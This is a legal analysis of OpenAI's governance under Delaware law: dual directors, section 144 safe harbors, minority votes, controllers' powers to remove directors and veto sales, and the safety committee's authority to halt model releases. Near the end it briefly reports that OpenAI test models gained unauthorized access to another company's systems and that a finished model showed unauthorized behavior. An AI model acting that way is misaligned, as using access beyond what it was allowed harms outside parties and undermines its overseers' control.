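The Foundation has eleven directors, and nine of them make up the whole board of OpenAI Group. Two of the nine joined in July 2026: David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). The business ties in this table come from Not For Private Gain (2026).

| Director | Foundation | OpenAI Group | Business ties |
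|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Chair | Chair | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman | Yes | Yes | OpenAI's chief executive; has invested in its partners and suppliers, including Helion Energy |
| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | Yes | Runs Quora, a major OpenAI customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Yes | Yes | None listed |
| Paul Nakasone | Yes | Yes | None listed |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Yes | Yes | His investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers |
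| Nicole Seligman | Yes | Yes | None listed |
| David Vélez | Yes | Yes | Runs Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Yes | Yes | Runs BNY, an OpenAI customer |
| Zico Kolter | Yes | Observer | None listed |
| Paul Christiano | Yes | Observer | Joined after the list appeared |

The attorneys general gave the Foundation until late October 2026 to have a second director who, like Kolter, sat only on its own board. In early September it still had only Kolter. Later that month it announced that Christiano would join its board and its Safety and Security Committee. Until 2021 Christiano led research at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend, and he later founded a nonprofit that works on the same problem. The Foundation didn't say in the announcement that he fills the required seat, but he fits the description, so it appears to have met the deadline.

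Christiano's appointment may help the Foundation oversee the company, but it doesn't help form a section 144 committee. Only directors of OpenAI Group can serve on that committee, and Christiano sits on the Foundation's board and attends OpenAI Group's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. The committee would need OpenAI Group directors who aren't also on the Foundation's board. There are none, and the attorneys general's conditions don't require any.

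The conditions require a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, but under a different test that mainly concerns ties to the company and its management. The board itself may decide whether an outside interest compromises a director's independence. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so the other eight qualify under a narrow definition. But a director who is independent of Altman can still owe a duty to the Foundation.

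### Whether a dual director can be disinterested

In *Weinberger*, the Delaware Supreme Court held that a person who sits on the boards of a parent and its subsidiary owes each company the same undiluted loyalty. These duties conflict when the companies bargain with each other, because a better deal for one is a worse deal for the other. The court mentioned that the companies could use an independent committee or the dual directors could abstain entirely, but abstention would leave nobody to vote at OpenAI Group.

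Section 144 disqualifies a director who has a material relationship with someone who stands to gain from the deal, if the relationship would reasonably be expected to impair the director's objectivity. The relationship can be financial, professional or of some other kind, which is broad enough to cover a seat on the Foundation's board, even though the section doesn't mention dual directors.

The Foundation's lawyers would have some good replies. Its outside directors don't personally gain money when the charity gets free computing. Under section 144, being chosen by a controller is not by itself evidence that a director has a conflict, so the Foundation's power to appoint the whole board isn't enough to show one. And because the two organizations have an identical mission, the lawyers could argue that a director who serves it faithfully serves both.

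The shared-mission argument is strongest for decisions that transfer nothing to the Foundation, such as free access for schools, but those decisions probably don't need a safe harbor. It is weak for the $2 billion request, because only OpenAI Group's board has to weigh the stockholders' financial interests.

The Court of Chancery faced a similar conflict in *In re Trados* (2013). Several directors of a software company were partners in venture capital funds that owned its preferred stock, which would be paid first in a sale. The court treated these directors as conflicted, even if they acted honestly, because they owed duties to the funds, whose interests differed from those of the common stockholders. The defendants still won because the common stock had no value, which made the sale fair.

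A Delaware judge would therefore probably find that none of OpenAI Group's nine directors was disinterested in a large deal with the Foundation. A small deal could be different, because a charity with $167 billion in assets might not have a material interest in, for example, a request for $1 million of engineers' time. If it didn't, a director's tie to the Foundation would matter less.

The overlap also doesn't prevent OpenAI Group from using the safe harbors for deals with anyone other than the Foundation. If it bought software from Taylor's company Sierra, the other directors could approve the contract, since the Foundation would have no special stake in it. OpenAI Group would need a committee of at least two disinterested directors only if most of the board had a conflict, according to Sidley's *Strayed from the Path*. Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman would be the obvious candidates,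 because Not For Private Gain lists no business ties for them.

### How the Foundation could create a committee

The simplest solution is for the Foundation to appoint directors who have no connection with the charity to OpenAI Group's board. The Foundation would need nobody's permission to do this. Two would meet the statutory minimum, but three would be safer. A post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance describes the requirement as a committee with at least two disinterested directors. On that reading, a committee of two would fail if a judge later disqualified either member.

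An existing director could instead resign from the Foundation's board and stay on OpenAI Group's. Resigning just before a negotiation would be less convincing, because a judge might wonder whether someone who had spent years putting the charity's mission first, and might hope to return, could bargain hard against the Foundation so soon afterward.

The Foundation could still dismiss these directors, however it found them. Most controllers can do this, and it doesn't disqualify a committee. But the Support and Services Agreement gives the Foundation's board the final decision on disputed requests, whereas a section 144 committee must have authority to reject them. If a committee refused the $2 billion request, the Foundation's board could override it. To use this safe harbor for a disputed request, the Foundation would probably have to promise in advance to accept the committee's decision.

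To use the safe harbor for a going-private deal, OpenAI Group would need approval from both a board committee and the minority stockholders. It could not meet these requirements with its present board, so the Foundation would have to prove that the deal was fair.

### What a stock market listing would change

Section 144 makes it easier for listed companies to defend their directors' independence. If a company's stock trades on a national exchange, a director who is not a party to a deal is presumed disinterested in it once the board determines that the director is independent under the exchange's rules. If the deal is with the company's controller, the board must also apply those rules to the director's ties with the controller, as though the controller were the listed company. The presumption is heightened, and a stockholder can overcome it only with substantial and specific facts.

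OpenAI Group is not listed, so its directors don't have this advantage. A stockholder who challenged a committee today would only need to show that a conflict was reasonably likely, and the board's own view of its members would carry no special weight.

The Court of Chancery first applied the presumption in *Ayers v. Foley*, decided on June 15, 2026. Simmerman, Sorrels and colleagues, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets New Section 144*, describe it as a heightened presumption of director independence. The plaintiff pointed to directors' pay, business relationships, shared board seats and joint minority investments in sports teams, but these were not enough to rebut the presumption, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *First Court of Chancery Decision Interpreting New DGCL Amendments*. The presumption did not protect committee members who had set their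 own pay. They were plainly interested, A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court of Chancery Applies Section 144 Heightened Independence Presumption* notes, and could rely only on proof that the pay was fair.

After a listing, the ruling would help directors such as Vélez and Vince, whose banks buy OpenAI's products, because an ordinary customer relationship would rarely be enough to rebut the presumption. D'Angelo, who runs Quora, a major OpenAI customer, might not receive the presumption at all. Exchange rules disqualify the head of a company that pays the listed company more than a set share of its own revenue.

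Dual directors might also try to use the presumption, and this is the Foundation's best chance of forming a committee from its existing board. Independence under exchange rules depends mainly on employment, family ties and payments, and director fees don't count against it. A director who has never worked for the Foundation could therefore qualify as independent of it while sitting on its board.

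*Ayers* offers some support because the court gave little weight to shared board seats. But two people who serve on another company's board only know each other, while a Foundation director owes a legal duty to the party on the other side of the deal. That fact is about as specific as any a stockholder could offer, and a court would probably find it sufficient to rebut the presumption. No Delaware ruling has decided the point, however, and a listing would make the outcome less certain.

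### What courts expect of a committee

After the Delaware Supreme Court upheld section 144, Akin Gump's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds SB 21* (2026) predicted that stockholders would begin challenging how companies had used it. Within eight months, stockholders had succeeded in two such challenges.

In *Dodiya v. Franklin*, decided on August 26, 2026, the Court of Chancery considered the sale of the food company Whole Earth Brands for $4.875 a share to a business controlled by Martin Franklin, whose son was Whole Earth's chief executive. According to the complaint, the son leaked confidential information to his father's company, and Whole Earth wrongly told stockholders that he had been kept out of the process. The court accepted that the board knew about the conflict and that a disinterested majority had approved the sale. Debevoise's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Significant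 Ruling on Amended Section 144* (2026) explains that the safe harbor still failed at this early stage because the board had not taken protective steps. Goodwin's *When the Safe Harbor Is Not Safe* (2026) concludes that a disinterested majority's vote does not automatically secure the safe harbor.

Keeping information confidential would be especially hard at OpenAI. A new committee negotiating with the Foundation would have to hide its strategy and lowest acceptable terms from the other nine directors, including the chair. Those nine would normally see everything important at the company.

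The other case more directly tests committees that negotiate with a controller. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, planned to issue new Class C shares to its stockholders, which would have let its founders, Matthew Prince and Michelle Zatlyn, sell about $3.6 billion of stock without losing any voting power. Bloomberg Law's *Cloudflare’s Restructuring Draws Legal Challenges From Investors* (2026) describes two lawsuits alleging that the founders could have reduced their stakes to as little as 2% and kept control. The company called the plan a fair way to keep its longtime leaders engaged, according to Law360's *Cloudflare Investors Seek Block On Founder Control Plan*.

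In October 2026 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster stopped the plan with a preliminary injunction. Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization* reports that he found a reasonable chance that stockholders could prove the committee had acted to appease the founders instead of advancing the company's interests.

Section 144 was central to the case. The fullest account is in Tian (2026), *Cloudflare’s appeal won’t fix what’s broken in Delaware’s Chancery Court*, a commentary written with Jeffrey Sonnenfeld that criticizes the ruling. According to the commentary, Laster agreed that section 144 applied and held that the directors were independent and had not been negligent, but found that the committee had not met the remaining requirement of good faith. Laster thought it had a "controlled mindset", a phrase from *Southern Peru* (2011), where a committee looked for ways to justify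 the price its controller wanted. His evidence included the directors' use of the messaging app Signal and Prince's temper.

Tian objects that bad faith has long meant something much worse in Delaware. In a 2006 case about Disney, the Delaware Supreme Court described it as intentionally neglecting one's duties, and held that even gross negligence was not enough. If a judge can find that independent, careful directors acted in bad faith because they were too accommodating, companies cannot rely on the safe harbor as the legislature intended.

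This is a serious objection, but in the older cases, courts were mostly deciding whether directors should be personally liable. Section 144 makes good faith a condition for shielding a deal from review, and a court could reasonably demand more before giving a controller that protection. A committee can avoid deliberate wrongdoing without really bargaining. The legislature also listed good faith separately from gross negligence, so it must have expected the good-faith requirement to exclude some committees that were not grossly negligent.

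Laster allowed an immediate appeal, and in November Cloudflare asked the Delaware Supreme Court to revive the plan, as Cedar News' *Cloudflare Asks Top Delaware Court to Revive Stock Restructuring* (2026) reports. If the justices adopt Tian's definition, an OpenAI Group committee of three new directors with good advisers and a careful record should be enough. If they agree with Laster, the committee will also need to show that it was willing to disappoint the Foundation, which it could do by cutting a request, asking for payment or refusing outright. Directors who approved every request because they sincerely admired the Foundation's work would be in a weak position.

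A similar dispute is pending over Meta's plan to create nonvoting shares. Investors have sued to block the plan, which they say would let Mark Zuckerberg sell billions of dollars of stock without giving up control. The Court of Chancery has set a hearing for January, according to Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court*. Law360's summary of the complaint does not mention section 144, and it is not yet clear whether Meta will rely on that section, though its lawyers would have good reason to if a committee approved the plan.

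The Foundation doesn't need a plan like these, because its Class N stock already separates control from ownership. It might need one if bankers wanted OpenAI to rearrange its share classes before a listing. Changes that strengthened the Foundation's control, or made it easier for the Foundation to sell shares while keeping control, would risk the same kind of lawsuit.

### A vote of the minority investors

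A minority vote avoids the problem of dual directors, because investors decide for themselves. The figures below exclude the Foundation's shares and assume full turnout and, as before, one vote per share. The later column uses the estimates given earlier of holdings after the March 2026 funding round. Not For Private Gain likewise calculates that the Foundation's stake fell to 22.3% if all the shares in the round were new.

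| | October 2025 | After the March 2026 round |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation, excluded from the vote | 26 points | 22.3 points |
| All minority investors | 74 points | 77.7 points |
| Needed for approval | more than 37 points | more than 38.9 points |
| Microsoft's share of the minority vote | 36.5% | 29.8% |
| SoftBank's share of the minority vote | no separate figure | 16.7% |
| Microsoft and SoftBank together | no separate figure | 46.5% |

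In October 2025, Microsoft held 27 of the minority's 74 percentage points. If Microsoft had opposed a deal, approval would have required the support of nearly 79% of the other minority shares. Dilution has since reduced that requirement to about 71%, so Microsoft has influence but no veto.

Microsoft and SoftBank would have much more power over the vote together. At full turnout, if both supported a deal, they would need only 2.7 more points, or about one in fifteen of the remaining shares. If both opposed it, more than 93% of the remaining shares would have to vote in favor. Because only votes cast count, the two could decide the result by voting together if turnout among everyone else fell below about 87%. After a listing, turnout would very likely be lower than that, since many small stockholders don't vote.

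These results depend on how many votes each investor actually has. If Microsoft still held the 27% reported in its 2026 accounts, the two companies would have 51.5% of the minority vote even at full turnout.

Some of the remaining equity may also carry no vote. Under Delaware law, each share has one vote unless the charter provides otherwise, and OpenAI Group's charter has several classes of stock. Investors can remove directors, so at least some ordinary shares vote on some matters. Employees may hold options or stock units, which have no vote until they become shares. If 10 of the remaining 41.6 points carried no vote, Microsoft and SoftBank would again have a majority, at about 53%.

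### When Microsoft or SoftBank would drop out

An investor's votes count only if the investor is disinterested, in much the same sense as a committee member. Wanting a higher share price does not disqualify an investor. Most employees should qualify too, since they work for OpenAI Group and not for the charity.

If OpenAI Group met the $2 billion request by buying computing from Microsoft, Microsoft's profit on the sale might give it a separate reason to vote yes. Whether that reason was material would depend on the size of the profit, since $2 billion is a small sum for a company of Microsoft's size. SoftBank would clearly be interested if it were buying shares that the Foundation wanted OpenAI Group's help to sell.

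The same rule limits how far either company could exploit its position. If Microsoft offered its support in return for better commercial terms from OpenAI, those terms would give it a private interest in the deal, and a judge could disregard its votes. For its votes to count, Microsoft would have to bargain for something that all minority investors would share, such as a smaller request or a cap on future ones.

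Excluding Microsoft would leave 54.6% of the company's equity, and SoftBank would hold about 24% of that remainder. Excluding both would leave 41.6%, so investors with slightly more than a fifth of the total equity could approve the deal. The remaining investors would include employees and companies such as Amazon and Nvidia, and Nvidia might itself be interested in a deal that involved buying chips.

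The vote must also be informed. In *Dodiya*, the stockholder vote failed along with the board's approval because stockholders had not received accurate information, according to LAW.co's *Seetal Dodiya v. Michael E. Franklin* (2026). OpenAI has not published the Support and Services Agreement or said how many shares the Foundation's warrant covers. Before a vote on either, it would have to disclose those terms to investors, including the employees who hold only a few shares.

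OpenAI Group could ask investors once a year to approve a budget for the Foundation's needs, which would be easier than holding a vote on every request for staff or computing. The approval would protect only what the budget described. For anything larger, the Foundation would have to get the investors' approval again or be ready to prove in court that the excess was fair.

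## Removing directors and blocking deals

The safe harbors help the Foundation when it makes a deal with OpenAI Group, but it can use some of its strongest powers without a deal. As a stockholder, it can replace OpenAI Group's directors or veto a sale of the company even if the board disagrees.

Laster (2024) explained in *In re Sears Hometown and Outlet Stores, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* that a controller can use its power in two ways. One is to work through the board by getting directors or managers to do what it wants. The controller then has the same duties as a director, because it is in effect making the company's decisions. If the Foundation told OpenAI Group's directors to cancel a product and they obeyed, a court could hold the Foundation to a director's duties.

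The controller can also use its stockholder rights, such as the right to sell or vote its shares or to remove a director. Ordinary stockholders may use these rights selfishly, but Delaware judges have disagreed about whether a controller may do the same.

### Refusing to sell and voting no

In *Bershad v. Curtiss-Wright Corp.* (1987), a stockholder complained that a controller had bought out the minority without looking for an outside buyer for the whole company. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected the claim, holding that even a majority stockholder has no duty to sell its shares merely because the sale would profit the minority. Stockholders may also vote for selfish reasons, or out of "whim or caprice", as long as they violate no duty to other stockholders. Laster complains that lawyers too often quote the right to vote selfishly and leave out the limit on it, as the defense had done in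 the case before him.

In *Thorpe v. CERBCO* (1996), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the duty of loyalty applies even when controllers vote against a sale of their company's assets. The Court of Chancery had ruled that they were free to vote against such a sale. The Supreme Court still let the controllers block the sale, because it would have radically changed the company, but found that they had breached their duties by interfering with the board's negotiations.

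A controller can also refuse to sell its shares for more than it is offering the minority. In *Mendel v. Carroll* (1994), the Carroll family owned about half of Katy Industries and had agreed to buy the rest at $25.75 a share. An outside bidder then offered to buy the whole company, eventually at $27.80 a share, but the family would not sell. Chancellor William Allen found no abuse, because the outsider's price included a premium for control, which the family already had and did not need to buy.

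Laster concluded from these cases that a controller that votes no or declines to sell has no enforceable duty, because it is only preserving the status quo. A controller that uses its votes to change the status quo has a limited duty. One that sells control also has a limited duty not to knowingly or recklessly sell to a buyer who will loot the company.

### Sears Hometown

Sears Hometown and Outlet Stores sold appliances and tools through two chains. Hometown, the larger chain, was losing more money every year, while Outlet had just returned to profit. The investor Edward Lampert held a majority of the stock through his funds but did not sit on the board. He also controlled the business that supplied many of Hometown's goods.

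In early 2019 a committee of three independent directors planned to liquidate all 514 Hometown stores in about eight weeks and keep the Outlet business. The committee's bankers valued the company at up to $9.58 a share under that plan, when the stock had fallen as low as $1.65. Lampert thought the plan would be a disaster. Independent dealers ran nearly all the stores under contracts that the company had no right to end early, so a liquidation might have led to more than 400 separate arbitrations. Management had assumed that the dealers' claims would cost the company very little.

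The committee told Lampert that it would start the liquidation on April 15 unless he agreed to buy Hometown or the whole company. He offered $2.25 a share, and the committee asked for $9.50. On April 15 he acted by written consent, which let him use his majority without calling a stockholders' meeting. He changed the bylaws so that liquidating Hometown required 90% of the board to approve it twice, at least thirty business days apart. He also removed the two committee members who had opposed him most openly and filled their board seats with people a friend had suggested.

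Minority stockholders sued, arguing that stockholders may not overrule the board on a matter the corporation statute leaves to directors. Laster rejected the argument because Delaware courts had already allowed a controller to do something similar. In *Frantz* (1985), a majority stockholder changed the bylaws to require unanimous board votes, which stopped the directors from diluting its stake, and the Delaware Supreme Court approved. The Court of Chancery struck down a similar bylaw in *Hollinger v. Black* (2004), but the controller in that case, Conrad Black, had promised in writing to support a sale process run by the board and was using the bylaw to get out of that promise.

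Laster held that a controller who uses stockholder powers to change the status quo must not harm the corporation or its minority stockholders intentionally or through gross negligence. A director's duty is more demanding, because a director must try to promote the corporation's interests.

No earlier decision had settled which standard of review applied when a stockholder interfered with the directors' work, as Lampert had. The judge chose enhanced scrutiny, which courts already used when directors interfered with stockholders' votes. Lampert therefore had to prove that he had acted in good faith for a proper purpose, that he had a reasonable basis for thinking he needed to act, and that his methods were reasonable.

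Lampert met this test. He had decades of experience in retail and had tried to negotiate before he intervened. As the largest stockholder, he had the most to lose if he was wrong. He could have replaced the whole board or blocked all its decisions, but he removed only two directors and restricted only one plan. Laster also found that Lampert was right about the dealers' claims.

The remaining committee member, Kevin Longino, did not think the company could continue as it was, so he negotiated a sale to Lampert. The minority received $3.21 a share, which combined Lampert's original $2.25 with $0.96 from selling Outlet to another buyer. Lampert had to prove that this buyout was entirely fair, and failed. He had paid too little for Hometown, and removing two of the three negotiators had badly weakened the committee's position. Laster awarded $18.3 million, which he later corrected to $8.7 million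 before interest, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lampert Wins $10 Million Damage Reduction in Sears Hometown Case* (2024).

The Foundation could remove directors lawfully and still lose a case over a deal their replacements approved. Suppose it dismissed directors who had refused its request for $2 billion worth of free computing, and the new directors agreed to it. Even if a court upheld the removals, it could treat them as strong evidence that the deal was unfair.

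### How much weight the ruling carries

The Delaware Supreme Court never reviewed Laster's reasoning. In April 2025 it refused to hear an early appeal about damages because Lampert had filed too late (Bloomberg Law, *Eddie Lampert’s Damages Case Declined by Delaware Supreme Court*, 2025). That December he settled for $9.37 million (Bloomberg Law, *Eddie Lampert Settles Challenge to Sears Hometown Restructuring*, 2025). The limited duty and the use of enhanced scrutiny therefore rest mainly on one trial judge's opinion, which another Chancery judge would take seriously but could decline to follow.

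Some practitioners disliked the ruling. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Sears and (the Limited Scope of) Controlling Stockholder Fiduciary Duties* (2024) warns that plaintiffs could argue that almost any vote by a controller changes the status quo, which could lead to a class action that a judge would not dismiss early. One reason for the concern was that controllers, unlike directors, might then have to pay damages for gross negligence.

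Under the 2025 amendments, a controller no longer owes damages for carelessness alone. But this change restricts only damages, so an investor could still argue that gross negligence justifies an order reversing a director's removal.

The section 144 safe harbors probably would not apply to most removals, because the Foundation would probably receive no private benefit from removing a director only to advance its mission. *Sears Hometown* would then be the closest guide to the Foundation's duties.

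Dechert's *Delaware Court of Chancery Identifies Fiduciary Duties and Standard of Review* notes that Laster did not decide which standard applies when a controller changes the status quo on a "clear day", when there is no dispute to influence. The *Maffei* decision, which applied the business judgment rule to Tripadvisor's move to Nevada, suggests that the standard would be lenient. If the Foundation replaced a director at the end of a normal term, it could expect similar treatment.

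### Knowing that investors will lose

Lampert believed he was saving every stockholder's money. If the Foundation intervened to protect its mission, it might expect investors to lose money and go ahead anyway. It is unclear whether a court would call this intentional harm.

Investors could point out that Laster at one point describes the duty as not harming the corporation "knowingly". Knowledge is easier to prove than a wish to cause harm. If the Foundation's papers predicted that an intervention would cost investors $100 billion, they would be strong evidence that it knew.

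The Foundation would reply that it was pursuing OpenAI Group's own purpose. Laster tied a controller's proper aims to the purpose in the company's charter. Sears Hometown was an ordinary corporation, so its proper aim was long-term value for stockholders. OpenAI Group's charter adds the Foundation's mission to that aim. On this view, an intervention that serves the mission doesn't harm the corporation, even if it lowers the share value.

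That reply addresses harm to the corporation better than harm to its stockholders, and the duty in *Sears Hometown* covers both. Still, because a public benefit corporation may give up some profit, the Foundation would probably win if it had considered the cost to investors and had a serious reason to accept it. Its case would be weaker if it had ignored that cost, or if a step that cost investors much less would have served the mission just as well.

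### When a board fights its controller

OpenAI Group's directors might try to resist the Foundation, as directors of the television company CBS resisted its controlling stockholder, National Amusements, in 2018. National Amusements, run by Shari Redstone, held 79.6% of CBS's votes but only 10.3% of its equity. Redstone wanted CBS to merge with Viacom, which National Amusements also controlled. A committee of five independent directors decided that the merger would be bad for CBS's other stockholders, and feared that Redstone would replace directors to force it through.

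The committee proposed a dividend of new voting shares to every stockholder. Nobody's economic stake would change, but National Amusements' share of the votes would fall from about 80% to 17%. The committee asked the Court of Chancery to stop National Amusements from interfering before the board could vote. About an hour before the hearing, National Amusements announced that it had changed the bylaws to require 90% of the directors to approve a dividend at two meetings. Three of the fourteen directors were its nominees, so they could block the dividend.

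Andre Bouchard, the head of the court, refused to restrain National Amusements in *CBS Corporation, et al. v. National Amusements, Inc., et al* (Bouchard, 2018). He accepted that the committee had a plausible claim that Redstone was breaching a controller's duties, largely because CBS had promised investors for years that an independent board would run the company. But he found that the harm was not irreparable, because the court could later set aside an unfair bylaw, an improper removal or an unfair merger. He also relied on an earlier decision that a controller is entitled to a chance to protect its control before directors take it away. No court had granted the kind of order the committee wanted.

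A majority of the CBS board then voted for the dividend, but the vote fell short of 90%. According to Kotler and McDonald's *Lessons from the CBS-NAI Dispute, Part IV* (2018), the two sides settled before a trial could decide whether the bylaw was valid. Kotler and McDonald, whose law firm represented National Amusements, expect such suits to be rare and courts to judge a controller's moves mostly after it has made them.

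OpenAI Group's directors would be in a weaker position than CBS's, who could at least argue that their charter let them issue the new voting shares. OpenAI Group cannot issue most kinds of stock with a vote on directors unless the Foundation agrees. In *Mendel*, Allen was willing to let a board dilute a controller that was about to commit a serious breach of duty, but his reasoning would not let directors ignore their company's charter. Morris James adds that Delaware courts look closely at any board action meant to weaken a stockholder's vote. All nine of OpenAI Group's directors also sit on the Foundation's board, so they could hardly plan a dilution without the Foundation knowing.

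Lampert and Redstone each used a majority of the ordinary votes to change the bylaws. The Foundation has only about 22% of those votes, assuming one vote per share, and the known terms of its Class N stock don't let it change the bylaws alone. If the board defied it, its main response would be to replace the directors. A judge probably wouldn't block the removals in advance but might review them soon afterward, because Delaware has a quick procedure for disputes about who is validly a director.

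Bouchard's finding that the committee had a plausible claim could still help OpenAI's investors. If OpenAI went public and its prospectus promised that independent directors would run the business, investors could cite that promise if the Foundation removed one of those directors.

### The Foundation replaces directors who won't dismiss the chief executive

The Foundation cannot dismiss OpenAI Group's chief executive directly, so it would have to persuade or replace the company's directors. Not For Private Gain warns that the power to replace them would mean little if the directors who sit on both boards were mainly loyal to the company. But the two boards could reach different results even if the directors on both voted the same way each time. Suppose OpenAI Group's directors vote five to four against replacing the chief executive. Kolter and Christiano also vote on the Foundation's board,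 and if they side with the four, that board favors the change six to five. The Foundation could then replace one of the five with a supporter, and the proposal would pass at OpenAI Group.

Investors' best argument would be that the Foundation had knowingly put the company at risk, and they could point to the staff revolt of November 2023. They could also argue that if the Foundation chose a new director on condition that the director vote for the dismissal, it was in effect making the board's decision, not just using a stockholder's power, and should have the full duties of a director.

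The Foundation would reply that the charter gives it the right to choose directors, that investors knew this when they bought their shares, and that the attorneys general expect it to use that right for the mission. It could add that Lampert removed two directors during a dispute and still won, and that replacing one would be more restrained.

If the removal was meant to overturn the board's decision, a court would probably apply enhanced scrutiny. The Foundation should pass if it had a serious reason for wanting a new chief executive, had tried to persuade the board first, and replaced no more directors than it needed to. Dismissing the chief executive would be a separate decision by the new board, which the business judgment rule would normally protect. That protection would be doubtful if the new director had simply followed the Foundation's instruction. OpenAI Group's directors must use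 their own judgment in balancing investors' interests, so the Foundation would be wiser to choose someone who shared its concerns without telling them how to vote.

### The Foundation vetoes a sale

Suppose a buyer offers $1.5 trillion for OpenAI Group and most investors want to accept. The Foundation refuses because it doubts the buyer would put safety first. With a 22% stake, it would turn down about $330 billion for itself and keep the other stockholders from receiving about $1.17 trillion.

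The investors' best argument is that *Bershad* lets a stockholder refuse to sell its own shares, while the Foundation would be blocking the sale of every stockholder's shares. *Thorpe* confirms that the duty of loyalty applies to a veto, and an investor could say that the Foundation was sacrificing the minority to its own purpose. The Foundation would answer that the controllers in *Thorpe* also blocked a sale that affected every stockholder, and the court allowed it. Selling OpenAI Group would change the company at least as radically as the sale in *Thorpe* would have.

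The Foundation has the much stronger argument. A court would most likely find that the Foundation had no enforceable duty to approve a deal, so it would not need to prove that its reasons for refusing were good. At most, the court might apply the business judgment rule.

Jones goes further in *Enterprise Foundations*, arguing that stockholders in a public benefit corporation have no complaint when a charity that controls it gives up profit for the public benefit, because they accepted this when they bought their shares. That argument is too broad as a general rule because the directors have a balancing duty, but it is fair when applied to a veto that the charter spells out.

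The Foundation could lose this advantage through its conduct before the veto. If it signed an agreement to support a sale process and then blocked the resulting deal, investors would compare it with Conrad Black. If it privately told a bidder to stay away, they could cite the CBS case, where Redstone allegedly did the same and Bouchard counted it toward the claim against her. And if the Foundation dropped its veto in return for an extra payment from the buyer, investors could challenge the sale as self-dealing.

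Outside pressure on a charity can also cost the other stockholders money. When the trust that controls the Hershey chocolate company tried to sell it in 2002, Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court, and the trustees abandoned the sale. A study that Jones quotes estimated that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of stockholders' wealth. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could put similar pressure on the Foundation. The Foundation must notify California's attorney general before it agrees to a change of control, but it can refuse one without notice to anyone.

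### The Foundation refuses new voting stock

OpenAI needs a great deal of outside money, and a large investor might ask for some control. Suppose OpenAI Group is running short of cash and an investor offers $50 billion for new shares that carry the right to elect two directors. The board wants to accept, but the Foundation refuses to approve the shares.

The Foundation's interest looks more selfish here than in a sale, because the refusal protects its own power. Investors would cite *IRA Trust v. Crane*, in which the Court of Chancery treated keeping control as a private benefit for the controller. They could also cite *Basho Technologies* (2018), in which the same court held a venture capital investor liable for using contractual vetoes to block a software company's other funding and then imposing its own terms.

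The Foundation would say that the controller in both cases got a deal through, while the Foundation had only refused one. It would rely on *Frantz* and the CBS ruling, which recognize that a controller may defend its control. It would add that OpenAI Group could, without the Foundation's consent, offer the same investor shares with no vote on directors, perhaps at a lower price. Investors were willing to join the $122 billion funding round in March 2026 without taking over the choice of directors.

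A court would probably treat a simple refusal like the veto of a sale and find no duty to enforce. If the board kept pushing and the Foundation removed directors to end the argument, the court would apply enhanced scrutiny to the removals. If the Foundation consented only after OpenAI Group made the Foundation's warrant more valuable, the change to the warrant would be self-dealing because the Foundation, like the controller in *Basho*, would have used its veto to get something for itself.

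The Foundation's position would be least certain if OpenAI Group were about to run out of money and nobody would invest without a vote on directors. Courts protect a controller who says no because refusing leaves the company as it was. A refusal likely to bankrupt OpenAI Group would not do that, and none of the Delaware decisions discussed here settles whether the controller could still refuse.

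## Halting a model on safety grounds

The Foundation can stop OpenAI Group from releasing a product, a decision that most companies leave to their managers and directors. Vetoing a sale, by contrast, is a stockholder's right. Investors would probably lose a suit over a model that OpenAI held back because of a documented hazard. They would have a better case if the delay had little to do with safety, or if the Foundation imposed it against the wishes of the company's board. Delaware's public benefit corporation statute protects directors who put a mission ahead of profit, but it doesn't mention controllers.

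### What the Safety and Security Committee can do

Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General, a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group must give the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can demand safeguards or halt a release even if the model falls within the company's own risk thresholds.

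Outsiders can't tell how far these powers extend. OpenAI has not published the contract or the September 2024 resolution that sets out the committee's authority. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI also has not publicly described how it interprets "safety and security". The published terms mention halting a release but not halting training, although the committee also oversees safety during a model's development.

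In May 2026, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the trial of Elon Musk's suit that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He also testified that the committee had met no pushback, according to Not For Private Gain, which cites the transcript. This is good evidence that the committee can delay a release without resistance, but weaker evidence that it could do so if the delay were long and expensive, because the public doesn't know how long these delays lasted or what they cost.

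OpenAI has also slowed down voluntarily. In July 2026 it disclosed that models it was testing had gained unauthorized access to another company's systems. On August 7 it said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was developing (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). By August 18 it had paused one type of training for two weeks and was still holding its largest planned run of that type, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It restarted its largest run on August 28.

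These precautions cost money. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected its new security controls to increase the computing needed for parts of its training by an average of 20%. In late September, OpenAI also held back a finished version, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had to weigh the model's greater persistence in completing tasks against unauthorized behavior. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar," according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

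OpenAI announced these steps as the company's own decisions. That fits the testimony of Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards and described OpenAI Group as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". It also lowers the Foundation's legal risk, because directors have more legal protection than a controller that overrules them.

### How sections 362 and 365 protect directors

Under section 362 of the corporation statute, a PBC is meant to operate responsibly and sustainably as well as to produce a public benefit. Section 365(a) requires its directors to balance that benefit, stockholders' financial interests, and the best interests of people whom the corporation's conduct materially affects. Those people need not be employees or customers. At OpenAI they could include a translator who loses work to ChatGPT or a hospital that hackers attack with a model's help. But they can't sue the directors for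 striking the wrong balance, because section 365(b) gives them no enforceable rights.

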